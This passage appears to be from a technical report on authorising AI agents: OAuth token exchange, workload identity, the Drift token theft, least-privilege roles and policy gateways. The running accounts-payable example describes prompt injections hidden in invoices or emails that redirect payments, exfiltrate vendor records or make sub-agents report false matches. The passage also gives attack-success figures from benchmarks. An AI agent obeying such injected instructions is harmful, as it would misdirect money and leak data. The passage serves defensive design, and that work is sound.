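The issuer (`iss`) is the authorisation server, which signs the token so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The optional `may_act` claim identifies the agent as a program that may act for Owen. The agent has its own token, with the agent's identifier as the subject (`sub`) and no mention of Owen.

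The harness sends both tokens to the authorisation server and asks for a narrower one. In simplified form, the request contains:

```
grant_type:          token exchange
subject_token:       Owen's token
subject_token_type:  JWT
actor_token:         the agent's token
actor_token_type:    JWT
audience:            payments
scope:               payments:create
```

JWT, short for JSON Web Token, is the format of the two tokens. The authorisation server validates both, and can use `may_act` to confirm that this agent may represent Owen. It should also authenticate the program making the request. Jones and colleagues warn that without this step, anyone who had stolen a token could trade it for others. If the request also satisfies the company's policy, the server returns a new token:

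```
{ "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "owen@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/ap-agent" },
  "aud": "payments",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1796465100 }
```

The subject is still Owen, and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The audience (`aud`) is the payment system, so the purchasing system should refuse this token. The scope has shrunk from three permissions to one. The expiry (`exp`) is in seconds since the start of 1970. It corresponds to 10:05 UTC on 5 December 2026, five minutes after the exchange and 55 minutes before Owen's own token expires.

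This protection can fail in several ways. If the harness leaves out the agent's token, the server can issue only an impersonation token, which names Owen but not the agent. Even with both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token names the agent, so a company should inspect the tokens it receives. A request that covers several systems can also include more access than the developer intended, because every listed scope applies to every listed system. For example, if a harness needs to read vendor records in one system and create payments in another, requesting "read" and "create" for both also requests permission to create vendors.

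The exchange leaves the original tokens valid and creates no lasting link between them and the new one. Revoking Owen's token therefore does not automatically revoke the agent's, which is one reason to keep the agent's token short-lived.

The scope `payments:create` does not restrict the vendor, amount or bank account. The IETF draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends transaction tokens for requests that pass through several internal services. These tokens carry details such as the amount, so a thief who finds one in a log file cannot reuse it for a larger payment. They don't help if the amount or bank account was already wrong when the token was created.

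Delegation also requires a user to grant the authority, and no clerk is present when an invoice arrives at two in the morning. OAuth allows the agent to obtain a token in its own name, but the payment system then has no user's permissions to check. The company could instead give the agent a refresh token, which the agent could use to obtain new access tokens after the clerk has gone home. The log would then record payments made on the clerk's behalf that the clerk knew nothing about.

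### Proving which program is asking

The agent's token is only as reliable as the evidence the authorisation server had when issuing it. Many programs identify themselves with an API key, a long fixed password stored in a configuration file. Anyone who copies the file can pose as the program. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agents, because the keys usually last a long time, are hard to replace and are not cryptographically tied to the program using them.

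Workload identity replaces the stored password with evidence about the running program, called a workload. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), a widely deployed version, gives each workload an identifier such as `spiffe://example.com/ap-agent`. Here, `example.com` is the trust domain, the area in which one organisation controls identities.

The accounts-payable agent starts without a password. A separate provisioning component collects facts about it, such as which machine it runs on, which software it contains and how the company deployed it, and compares them with rules the administrators have set. If they match, the component gives the agent a short-lived credential and a new private key. A copy of the agent's code on an attacker's laptop would fail this check. The component can repeat the check each time the credential needs renewal.

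The agent can then prove its identity with the private key, without revealing it. One common method is mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates and prove that they hold the matching keys. If a proxy between the agent and the payment system ends the connection and opens a new one, the proof may not reach the payment system. In that case, the agent can sign the request itself.

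Anyone who holds a bearer token, by contrast, can use it without further proof. SPIFFE offers both bearer credentials and credentials tied to a key, so adopting SPIFFE does not by itself make a stolen credential useless. The payment system must also require proof that the caller holds the key.

Workload identity establishes which program is making a request, but not why. An agent that has followed an injected instruction still passes every check because it runs on the same machine with the same software and key. Its identifier may also stay the same after someone edits its prompt. OpenAI therefore recommends recording other information along with the program's identity, including an inventory of the agent's software and identifiers for the task and session.

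### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens to take data from companies that had connected Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to their customer records. Many of the records were in Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the investigators' account from Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm, Mandiant.

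The attacker was active in customers' Salesforce systems from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. They first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a system, then ran queries to export records, including one for up to 10,000 cases. The investigators concluded that the main aim was to find more credentials. The attacker searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon Web Services keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service, any of which could give access to customers' other systems.

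On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Eight days later, the investigators found that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

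The stolen tokens were valid, and they worked from IP addresses that included rented cloud servers and exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The investigators reported no prompt injection or mistake by Drift's model, and they found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

If Salesforce had required proof of a private key, the tokens alone would not have given the attacker access. That protection would have failed if the attacker could also take the keys or use them on Drift's own servers. Short-lived access tokens would have helped less, because the attacker had refresh tokens too. The clearest lesson is to limit the scope of an agent's access. Chat agents might need to look up a customer or open a support case, but few would need to export thousands of cases.

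Drift's separate identity also had some benefits. Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke Drift's tokens as a group, without resetting every employee's login. The attacker deleted records of the query jobs, but the underlying logs survived, and investigators could tell customers to look for activity by the Drift connection user. In Google Workspace, the attacker could reach only accounts that someone had connected to Drift. If Drift had used a general administrator's account, the damage could have been wider and the logs harder to interpret.

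### Whose permissions count

Once a token identifies both Owen and the agent, the company needs a rule for combining their permissions. The safest is to allow an action only if the user, the agent and the task all permit it:

```
effective authority = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions
```

The symbol ∩ means intersection, or the items that all the sets have in common. Suppose Owen's colleague Moira may enter invoices and maintain vendor records but may not release payments. The task is to pay one Harlow Paper invoice:

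| Permission | Moira | Owen | Agent | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read vendor records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit vendor records | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Read purchase orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Create payments | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change payment limits | No | Yes | No | No |

If Moira asks the agent to pay the invoice, it can use only the permissions they both have, which are reading vendor records and reading purchase orders. The payment fails, although the agent could make it for someone authorized to pay invoices. This prevents a confused deputy attack, because Moira cannot use the agent to do something she lacks permission to do. The same check would have stopped the insider who asked a patching agent to delete firewall logs.

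If Owen asks, the intersection also includes creating payments, so the agent can pay the invoice. It still excludes editing vendor records, even though the agent's service account has that unnecessary permission. An injected instruction to change Harlow's bank details in the database would therefore fail.

But the PDF could instead contain an instruction to send this one payment to a new account. Owen, the agent and the task all have permission to create payments, so the intersection rule would allow it and the attacker would get the money. The rule could stop this only if the company had limited the task to paying the account already on file.

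The rule also depends on who writes the task's permissions. If the agent's model writes them after reading the invoice, an attacker's text can influence them. OpenAI suggests creating a task token at the start, tied to the user and the running agent, and exchanging it for narrower credentials as work proceeds. This limits the agent's permissions before it reads any mail. Kasselman and colleagues do not settle how to turn a request in ordinary language into a set of permissions.

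OAuth also does not apply the intersection automatically. Jones and colleagues leave the choice of permissions to the authorisation server's policy, which the company has to configure. The payment system must also use the result. Kasselman and colleagues require systems that receive a token to consider both the agent and the user when deciding on access. If the payment system looks only at the subject, it will treat the agent as Owen, as it would under impersonation. Microsoft also advises every downstream system to check permissions again on each call instead of assuming the agent's software has done so.

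An intersection of individual permissions can also fail to protect information that sources reveal only in combination. The agent that worked out colleagues' salaries from budget documents and offer letters had permission to read each one. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how a company should decide whether a user may see information an agent has assembled from several sources. The token exchange does not resolve this, because a scope covers access to a source and not what a reader can infer from it.

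### Authority passed to sub-agents

The accounts-payable agent might start a sub-agent to match invoices against purchase orders. Under the intersection rule, the sub-agent gets only the parent's permissions that its smaller task requires. When Owen starts the work, the parent can read vendor records, read purchase orders and create payments, but the sub-agent can only read purchase orders. If the sub-agent starts another agent, that agent cannot create payments either, because it can only receive permissions the sub-agent has.

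An instruction injected into a purchase order could still make the sub-agent report a false match, and the parent agent might pay based on that report. Narrower authority prevents the sub-agent from sending money itself, but doesn't ensure that its reports are accurate.

To give the sub-agent its own token, the harness carries out another exchange. The new token can record the chain by placing one actor inside another:

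```
"sub": "owen@example.com",
"act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/order-matcher",
         "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/ap-agent" } }
```

The outer actor is the program making the request, and the inner one acted before it. Jones and colleagues specify that a receiving system must base its decision on the current actor and the token's main claims, and treat earlier actors as information only. The purchasing system can log that the accounts-payable agent started the matcher, but it may not refuse access for that reason. Because recording the chain doesn't reduce authority, the authorisation server has to reduce it each time it issues a token.

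Developers can skip all this by letting sub-agents use the parent's credentials. At a July 2026 meeting of the IETF's working group on workload identity, Karthik Rampalli said that every request then appears to the receiving system to come from the parent. Two attendees objected, according to the minutes. One asked how agents could share a credential that requires proof of a private key, and the other pointed out that OAuth already had ways to prevent sharing. Both objections suggest that using existing tools well would avoid much of the problem, though neither helps a company whose agents still use bearer tokens.

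Some specialists doubt that authority should always shrink along a chain. Justin Richer, who co-chairs the workload identity group, said at another meeting that week that limiting authority as it crosses a boundary often means expanding it within a narrower area. If Hardy's compiler had been limited to permissions the user also had, it could not have recorded its own usage statistics. The payment system also needs to write to its own audit log, whatever Owen's permissions are. A system can use its own authority for its own records and the delegated token for everything the user requested.

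### What NIST and the IETF have settled

NIST is still planning its main project on agent identity. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. Under the proposal, the center would use commercially available products to demonstrate existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, and eventually publish a practical guide. The paper also includes basic questions, such as how to give an agent least privilege when nobody can fully predict its actions. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, but that the demonstration project was still only planned in November.

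In the meantime, NIST has published more limited material. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued that agents need a strong identity foundation, and in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for building one. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidance on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidance covers how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidance is not specifically about agents, but much of it should apply to their tokens too.

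The IETF is further along, with a draft text, but it has no standard either. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues began as a proposal from individuals at companies including Amazon Web Services, Okta and OpenAI. It treats agents as workloads and combines existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol. At the July meeting, several attendees supported it, while one objected that it conflated definitions and another wanted to separate agents from workloads. The working group has since adopted it, and by September a working-group draft had replaced the original. Adoption gives the group a text to revise, but it is not IETF approval. Some of the specifications the draft combines are also unfinished. In July, IETF slides listed seven working-group documents on workload identity, all of them still drafts.

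IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by contributors to the agent draft, argues that the field has the standards it needs but has not yet assembled them. This is largely right for a company that controls its own agent, authorisation server and payment system. Such a company could build the Harlow Paper exchange with RFC 8693 today. The argument is weaker when several organisations or products have to interpret the same token.

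RFC 8693 puts the agent in the `act` claim, while Kasselman and colleagues put it in `client_id`, the claim for the program that requested the token. A payment system that checks only one of these claims could miss the agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications provide no consistent way to represent delegation across several kinds of token. Longer chains of delegation are even harder to represent. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) observes that RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending and validating the list. The paper proposes six ways to do this, which suggests that the field is far from agreeing on one.

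The draft *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), written at Anthropic, adapts the agent identity framework for platforms that run many agents for each customer. *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Kuehlewind, 2026) proposes a group to work on auditing AI agents, including records of who delegated authority to them.

A separate IETF session in July considered a new working group on communication between agents. According to the IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), attendees favoured forming the group by 154 to 51 but rejected its initial scope by 124 to 38. The proposal left identity to the existing groups. One attendee, Naveed Ihsanullah, objected that those groups deal with expiring credentials for running programs, not with who remains responsible for an agent afterwards. A token might show that the accounts-payable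 agent acted for Owen on a certain morning, but an auditor two years later would also need to know who owned the agent.

Agents from outside the company are another unresolved problem. Harlow Paper might use its own agent to message the accounts-payable agent about unpaid invoices. The first phase of NIST's project excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Until the two companies agree on how to verify each other's agents, the accounts-payable agent should treat those messages like any other email from an unknown sender.

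## Limiting permissions to the task

The intersection rule protects a company only if someone has chosen the task's permissions well. For the accounts-payable agent, this means deciding in advance which tools the model is given, which records it may access, which operations it may perform and for how long.

Companies usually set employees' permissions by job. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that they settled for this because nobody could issue a person new permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute a new set of permissions each time. But the text often omits information the software needs to set them correctly.

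### Roles, tools and time limits

Microsoft advises companies to build roles around the smallest meaningful units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, instead of around teams. It also recommends separate roles for reading and writing. The accounts-payable agent has one broad role, which the company could replace with four:

| Role | Permitted operations | Records | When the role is active |
|---|---|---|---|
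| Read invoices | Read messages and attachments | The invoices folder | While the agent processes an invoice |
| Match orders | Read vendor records and purchase orders | Active vendors and open orders | While the agent processes an invoice |
| Draft replies | Save drafts | The shared mailbox | When an invoice raises a question |
| Pay invoices | Create one payment | Orders that match an invoice | For five minutes after the purchasing system records a match |

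The new roles exclude permissions to edit vendor records and send mail, which the agent's tools never needed. They also withhold the payment permission while the agent reads a stranger's PDF. This protection is partial because the PDF's text stays in the model's context and can still affect the payment once the fourth role becomes active. The roles also don't restrict the payment amount or the bank account. Restricting those requires checking the contents of each call.

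A tool allowlist specifies the tools an agent may call, and the harness blocks calls to any others. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists giving an agent access to every available tool as a common mistake. A company using an agent also has to narrow the permissions of the agent's service account, because someone who steals the account's token can bypass the harness.

The harness can also change the list of available tools as the work proceeds. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) treats a visible tool as a temporary grant of authority. In this system, each tool's description lists the facts it requires and the facts it produces. Software searches for a chain of tools that leads from the task's current state to its goal, and shows the model only the tools for the next step. It hides a risky tool, such as one that sends email or transfers money,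 until a trusted step has produced an authorisation fact, such as "payment confirmed". If the user asks only for a summary of an email, the tool for sending email never appears.

This was tested on a synthetic benchmark with 100 tools. The benchmark included 80 tasks designed to get an agent to use a risky tool too early, each with three injected instructions. In the main test, the agent was a simple program that followed every injected instruction that named a visible tool.

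| Tools the agent could see | Average number of risky tools visible | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those whose required facts were available | 1.51 | 75% |
| Those for the next step towards the goal | 0.20 | 25% |
| The same, with risky tools hidden until authorised | 0.18 | 0% |

Cutting the list from 100 tools to ten relevant ones did not stop any injections, because the tool the attacker wanted was still among the ten. The full system stopped all of them, and the agent still completed every task. Iyer and Suresh Babu repeated the last two tests with seven language models and got the same 25% and 0% with each.

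The 0% is almost true by definition, since an agent cannot use a tool that the harness refuses to run. Making sure the authorisation facts are reliable is harder. When Iyer and Suresh Babu let injected text forge those facts, 25% of attacks succeeded. They also wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems.

This method would hide `submit_payment` from the accounts-payable agent while it drafts a reply to a vendor. It would help much less with an invoice that the company really owes, because the agent needs the payment tool to pay it and the system doesn't check which account the model enters.

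Just-in-time access is permission that a company grants when a task needs it and withdraws when the task ends. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity the same and activating a temporary role for work that needs more privilege. It warns that temporary access without automatic expiry becomes permanent in practice.

What activates the role matters as much as how long it stays active. If the model's output alone can activate "Pay invoices", an injected instruction can cause the agent to activate it. The time limit would then hinder an attacker who stole the token between payments, but not one who had manipulated the agent. In the table of roles, the trigger is a match in the purchasing system, so an attacker would need an invoice that matches a real, open order.

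A company can also limit how many times an agent uses a permission. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that issues a signed capability token for each permitted tool at the start of a session. By default, a token expires after 600 seconds or 50 successful uses. These limits would be far too high for payments, since 50 payments of £20,000 come to £1 million. A limit of one use per matched invoice would suit the accounts-payable agent better.

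In one test, SafeHarness reduced attack success from 49.2% to 26.4%, while the share of tasks that received a meaningful response fell only from 95.25% to 94.25%. These figures cover the whole system, which has three other layers of defence, so how much the expiring tokens contributed is unknown.

A fixed time limit can still leave a permission active for too long. *Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes revoking each permission as soon as the step that justified it is over. *CreepScope* (2026) similarly distinguishes authorising each call correctly from maintaining least privilege over an agent's whole life. Revoking a permission immediately still doesn't remove what the agent has already read. If it looked up Harlow Paper's bank details at ten o'clock, they may still be in its context at eleven, after its permission to read them has ended.

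### Excess permissions and the year-end task

Excess privilege is the set of permissions granted minus the set of permissions needed:

```
excess = permissions granted − permissions needed
```

A company can look up which permissions it has granted an agent, but it has to estimate which ones the agent needs. The most obvious evidence is the agent's log.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent's original role permits 40 operations. In October, an administrator checks the log for the past six months and finds that the agent used six of them: reading messages, reading attachments, looking up vendors, looking up purchase orders, saving drafts and creating payments. The other 34 seem unnecessary, so the administrator removes them.

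Nothing goes wrong until January, when the finance team is preparing the annual accounts and asks the agent to list goods that the company has received but not yet paid for. The task fails because the agent needs to read delivery records and run a report on unpaid orders, two operations it had no reason to use in the summer. The agent needed eight operations in total, so only 32 of its original permissions were unnecessary, and the administrator had removed two too many. With a deadline approaching, the finance team may ask for the old role back, which would restore all 32 unnecessary permissions.

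A log can also overstate an agent's needs, because the agent may have used more privileges than its task required. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases.

*Aletheia* (2026) describes a more direct test for coding agents, which removes a permission and checks whether the agent can still complete its task. The result depends on which tasks are tested, so without a test for the year-end list, this method would have led to the same mistake as the log. The finance team's calendar would have been better evidence than either. The company could grant the two extra operations for the first two weeks of each January.

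There is some evidence of how much excess real products have. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, examined nine connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail. They compared the number of operations that each connector's permissions allowed with the number allowed by the smallest set of permissions that would support its tools. Three connectors had no excess, but six did:

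| Connector | Operations allowed | Operations under the smallest set | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 | 19 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 | 18 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 | 3 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors had permission to change and delete emails and events, although the interface listed only reading. OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed these products since 2025, and the sample of nine connectors is small and includes no agents that companies built for themselves. The comparison probably understates the excess permissions for any single task, because it counts everything a connector's tools can do as needed, even when an agent only has to find one email.

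A count of operations also gives every excess permission the same weight, even though one unneeded permission to edit vendors' bank details is more dangerous than 30 to read public price lists.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

Suppose one permission lets the agent read vendor records, including bank details and contract prices, and another lets it send email. With only one of these permissions, the agent can't email the records to an outsider, because it lacks either the records or the ability to send email. With both, it can follow an injected instruction to email the whole vendor list to an attacker, using only permitted operations.

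An administrator who reviews permissions one at a time will miss risks that arise only when permissions are combined. Reviewing combinations is much more work, since 40 operations form 780 pairs. Removing excess permissions first also reduces this work, because six operations form only 15 pairs.

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes prohibiting certain combinations of permissions. The accounts-payable agent could have a rule that no task may combine reading vendor records with sending mail. The four new roles comply with this rule because the agent only saves drafts, which a clerk then sends. But data could still leave in a draft, since the clerk may not read every one closely, or in a payment's reference field, which can carry a little text to whoever owns the receiving account. The rule works only if the administrator has identified every way that data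 can leave.

Splitting the permissions between two agents may not help, because an agent that reads records can pass them in an ordinary message to another that sends mail. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore proposes analysing, at the design stage, how permissions combine across all of a company's agents.

Dangerous combinations can also develop gradually, through changes that each look reasonable to the person who approves them. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent read access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than intended instead of redesigning the role.

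### Deciding what a task needs

Nobody fully knows which permissions an agent needs until it has made a plan, and the plan may change when it reads its first document. For example, the agent might need to search old correspondence if an invoice has no order number, or look up an exchange rate if the invoice is in a foreign currency. Christodorescu and colleagues note that erasing the agent's context before changing its permissions would keep untrusted text from influencing the new permissions, but the agent might lose information it needs.

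Even a complete plan doesn't always determine a single smallest set of permissions. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. In about 30% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services, two or more sets of permissions were each as small as possible, and none contained another. For Google, the figure was 3.2%.

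One of Xu's examples is reading information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One permission that is sufficient for this task covers 286 operations in 10 services, including some that write data, while another covers 565 operations in 27 services but only allows reading. To choose between them, the company has to judge whether it is more worried about damage or disclosure.

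A company can have administrators set an agent's permissions in advance, let software infer them from the request, or let the agent ask for more as it works.

Administrators' policies exist before any email arrives, so an attacker's text can't change them. But they cover only the tasks that someone foresaw. People may respond by granting too much access, and Microsoft warns against giving an agent an administrator's role to get a pilot working and never reducing it. Research can make this approach look easier than it is. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested tokens limited to a single task, but the researchers supplied the permitted actions and resources for each task themselves. A company would have to do that work before it could expect similar results.

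Explicitly stating what an agent is allowed to do seems worthwhile. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) tested three coding agents with software that judges whether the user has authorised each action. Under the original requests, the software wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions, and stronger models did not consistently do better. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. When the researchers stated the rules and ran the tasks again, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action.

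Accounts departments also have unwritten rules. Everyone on the finance team may know to phone a vendor before paying into a new bank account, but a model cannot reliably infer this from a request to pay an invoice.

Inferred permissions can adapt to tasks that no administrator foresaw, but the inference may be wrong. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes earlier tests in which leading models both withheld access that a task needed and granted access that it didn't need. An attacker may also be able to manipulate the inference. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) reduces that risk by setting the limits before the agent sees any text from files or tools.

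This works well when a programmer types a request. It is less useful for the accounts-payable agent, because an email from outside the company starts each task. The only trusted text is the standing instruction to match and pay invoices, which is the same for every task.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, try to infer the exact calls that a task implies. In their system, PAuth, the user signs the text of the task, and each service uses a language model to translate it into simple code. Conventional software then works out from the code which calls the service should expect. If Owen asked the agent to pay Harlow Paper the amount on its purchase order, the payment system might expect this:

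```
submit_payment(
  vendor = "Harlow Paper",
  amount = get_purchase_order("PO-7735").amount,
  bank_account = get_vendor("Harlow Paper").bank_account
)
```

The systems that hold the purchase order and vendor record sign the values they return, so the agent can't alter them unnoticed. If an injected instruction leads the agent to enter another bank account, the payment system detects the mismatch and asks Owen. An OAuth scope such as `payments:create` would allow the payment.

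Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that deviated from them, for example by changing a recipient. PAuth stopped every deviating call and referred it to the user. It completed 71 of the original tasks without consulting the user, and all 100 after the researchers rewrote them to include missing details. The first result is probably closer to ordinary use, since people often leave details out.

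PAuth also relies on the user to review each task carefully and on the service's model to translate it correctly. For the accounts-payable agent, a clerk would have to write and sign a precise task for every invoice, which is much of the work the company wanted to automate. If the task were only "pay the invoices in the mailbox", the details would come from the emails, and PAuth would prompt the clerk about each payment.

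In Noyan's design, a role sets the maximum permissions, and software classifies the task to choose among them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt may lead such a system to grant more than the user intended. The role limits the harm, because a manipulated prompt could obtain every permission the role allows but none beyond it.

**Requests for more access** let an agent start with no permissions and obtain them as its plan develops. This is how MiniScope works. The agent submits a plan, and the software solves an optimisation problem:

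```
minimise    total cost of the chosen permissions
so that     at least one chosen permission covers each planned call
```

MiniScope chooses the permissions that cover the agent's planned actions while allowing the fewest operations in total. For example, if the agent plans to look up one vendor and one purchase order, it could use a permission to read vendors, which allows 3 operations, and a permission to read orders, which allows 4. It could also use a single permission to read the whole purchasing system, which allows 12. MiniScope chooses the two narrow permissions because they allow only 7 operations together. The user can then allow the request once, for the session or always, or refuse it.

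When Zhu and colleagues also gave this problem to language models, the commercial models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and the open-source models in 20–34%. Newer models may do better, though Xu found that six leading models still had difficulty choosing permissions in 2026. Given a list of sufficient options, they almost always avoided any that included all of another option's permissions and more. But in 22.1% of 1,708 decisions, another option matched or beat their choice on all four of Xu's measures of risk. MiniScope's calculation can also choose badly because it counts operations. It would prefer the BigQuery permission that can write data to the one that allows more operations but can only read.

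A more serious problem is that MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for the agent's plan, and that plan may not be what the user wanted. If instructions in an email lead the agent to try to delete messages, MiniScope will request permission to delete them, and the user has to notice that something is wrong. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on their habits. If a user tires of confirming requests and chooses "always allow", the temporary permission becomes permanent.

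Zhu and colleagues measured the size of the permissions, the number of confirmations and the added running time (1–6%), but not attack success or task completion. Their guarantees do not cover attacks that need no new permission, such as an invoice with a false bank account.

Administrators can write most of the accounts-payable agent's permissions in advance, because its duties are stable and the finance team knows when the unusual ones occur. Requests for more access can cover exceptions, such as an invoice in a foreign currency. A general-purpose assistant has no fixed list of duties, because it takes on whatever employees ask. It therefore has a greater need for inferred permissions, and it also needs a firm upper limit on what the software can infer.

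## Checking each action outside the model

The accounts-payable agent's narrower roles do not restrict the amount or bank account of each payment, because those details appear only in the tool call. A policy gateway, a program outside the model, inspects each call before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person.

### How a policy gateway decides

The gateway sits between the agent and the company's systems. For each call, it receives the tool's name and the arguments the model wrote. The platform running the agent adds facts the model can't change, such as which agent is calling, for which user and for which task. The gateway can also look up records itself. It then applies fixed rules, so the same call and records always produce the same result.

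Checking actions at a gateway works only if every call passes through it, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe a gateway that holds the credential for the business system, so the agent cannot log in directly. They work for Redpanda, a data software company that runs its own version of the design.

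The gateway's decision must not rest on the model's own account of what it is doing. If the payment tool had a field for the reason, a model could write "approved by Owen on 3 December" whether it had seen a real approval or followed an injected instruction. When an action requires approval, the gateway should check for it in the system where Owen records approvals.

Giving the model written rules is also not enough. Millstone and colleagues tested agents with and without six written rules for handling data. With the rules, the share of trials in which an agent's final answer disclosed an exact protected value fell from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, down from 55.1%, and forbidden changes to the business systems still happened in 5.5%, down from 8.1%. The rules mostly changed the final answers, which the agents wrote after they had already read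 the data or made the change. With the gateway added, no protected data reached the model and no forbidden changes happened in any trial.

A short policy for the accounts-payable agent's payments could look like this:

```
for each submit_payment call:
    order  = purchasing system's record of call.purchase_order
    vendor = vendor database's record of order.vendor

    block     if order does not exist or is not open
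    block     if call.vendor is not order.vendor
    block     if call.bank_account is not vendor.bank_account
    block     if call.amount is more than order.unpaid_amount
    escalate  if call.amount is more than £10,000
    otherwise allow, and subtract call.amount from order.unpaid_amount

for any tool without a rule: block
```

Harlow Paper's real invoice produces a call that passes every check. The forged invoice, with its hidden text about a change of bank, produces a call that differs only in the account number:

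| Check | Real invoice | Forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Is order PO-7735 open? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the vendor the one on the order? | Yes, Harlow Paper | Yes, Harlow Paper |
| Is the bank account the one on file, ending 0417? | Yes | No, it ends 8862 |
| Is £4,180 within the unpaid amount? | Yes | Not checked |
| Is the amount £10,000 or less? | Yes | Not checked |
| Decision | Allow | Block |

The gateway blocks the payment without needing to detect the hidden text, and it would also block it if the model had misread a digit. Without the subtraction in the policy's last step, the agent could pay the same order repeatedly.

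If Harlow really had changed banks, the gateway would block the genuine payment until someone verified the change and updated the vendor record. *aiAuthZ* (2026) found a similar problem on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in the results of an agent's tools. A gateway with a strict list of approved payees blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and task completion fell from 100% to 80%. The two 2026 models in the test resisted the attack without any defence, so the gateway made the agents less useful without reducing the measured rate of successful attacks. The test used only 20 task-attack pairs per condition and one kind of attack.

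### Writing new rules for each task

Unlike the accounts-payable agent, a general assistant needs different rules for each request. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules and a conventional program controls how they change.

In an example from the Progent paper, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the workplace chat service Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow the agent to read mail and post to Slack. Before these take effect, an SMT solver (software that can prove whether a logical statement holds for all possible values) compares them with the existing rules. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval. Progent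 blocks any call that no rule covers.

Suppose one of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The instruction may lead the model to propose a rule for sending mail, but the solver will classify the rule as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates were expansions.

Somebody still has to judge that 6% well. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. It fell to 2.5% when they kept the first policy throughout, and to 0% when a person with strong security awareness reviewed the first policy and each expansion. Most of the protection therefore came from rules that the model wrote before it received any untrusted text. This approach would protect the accounts-payable agent less,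 because its standing instruction contains little about any particular invoice.

### Labels that follow the data

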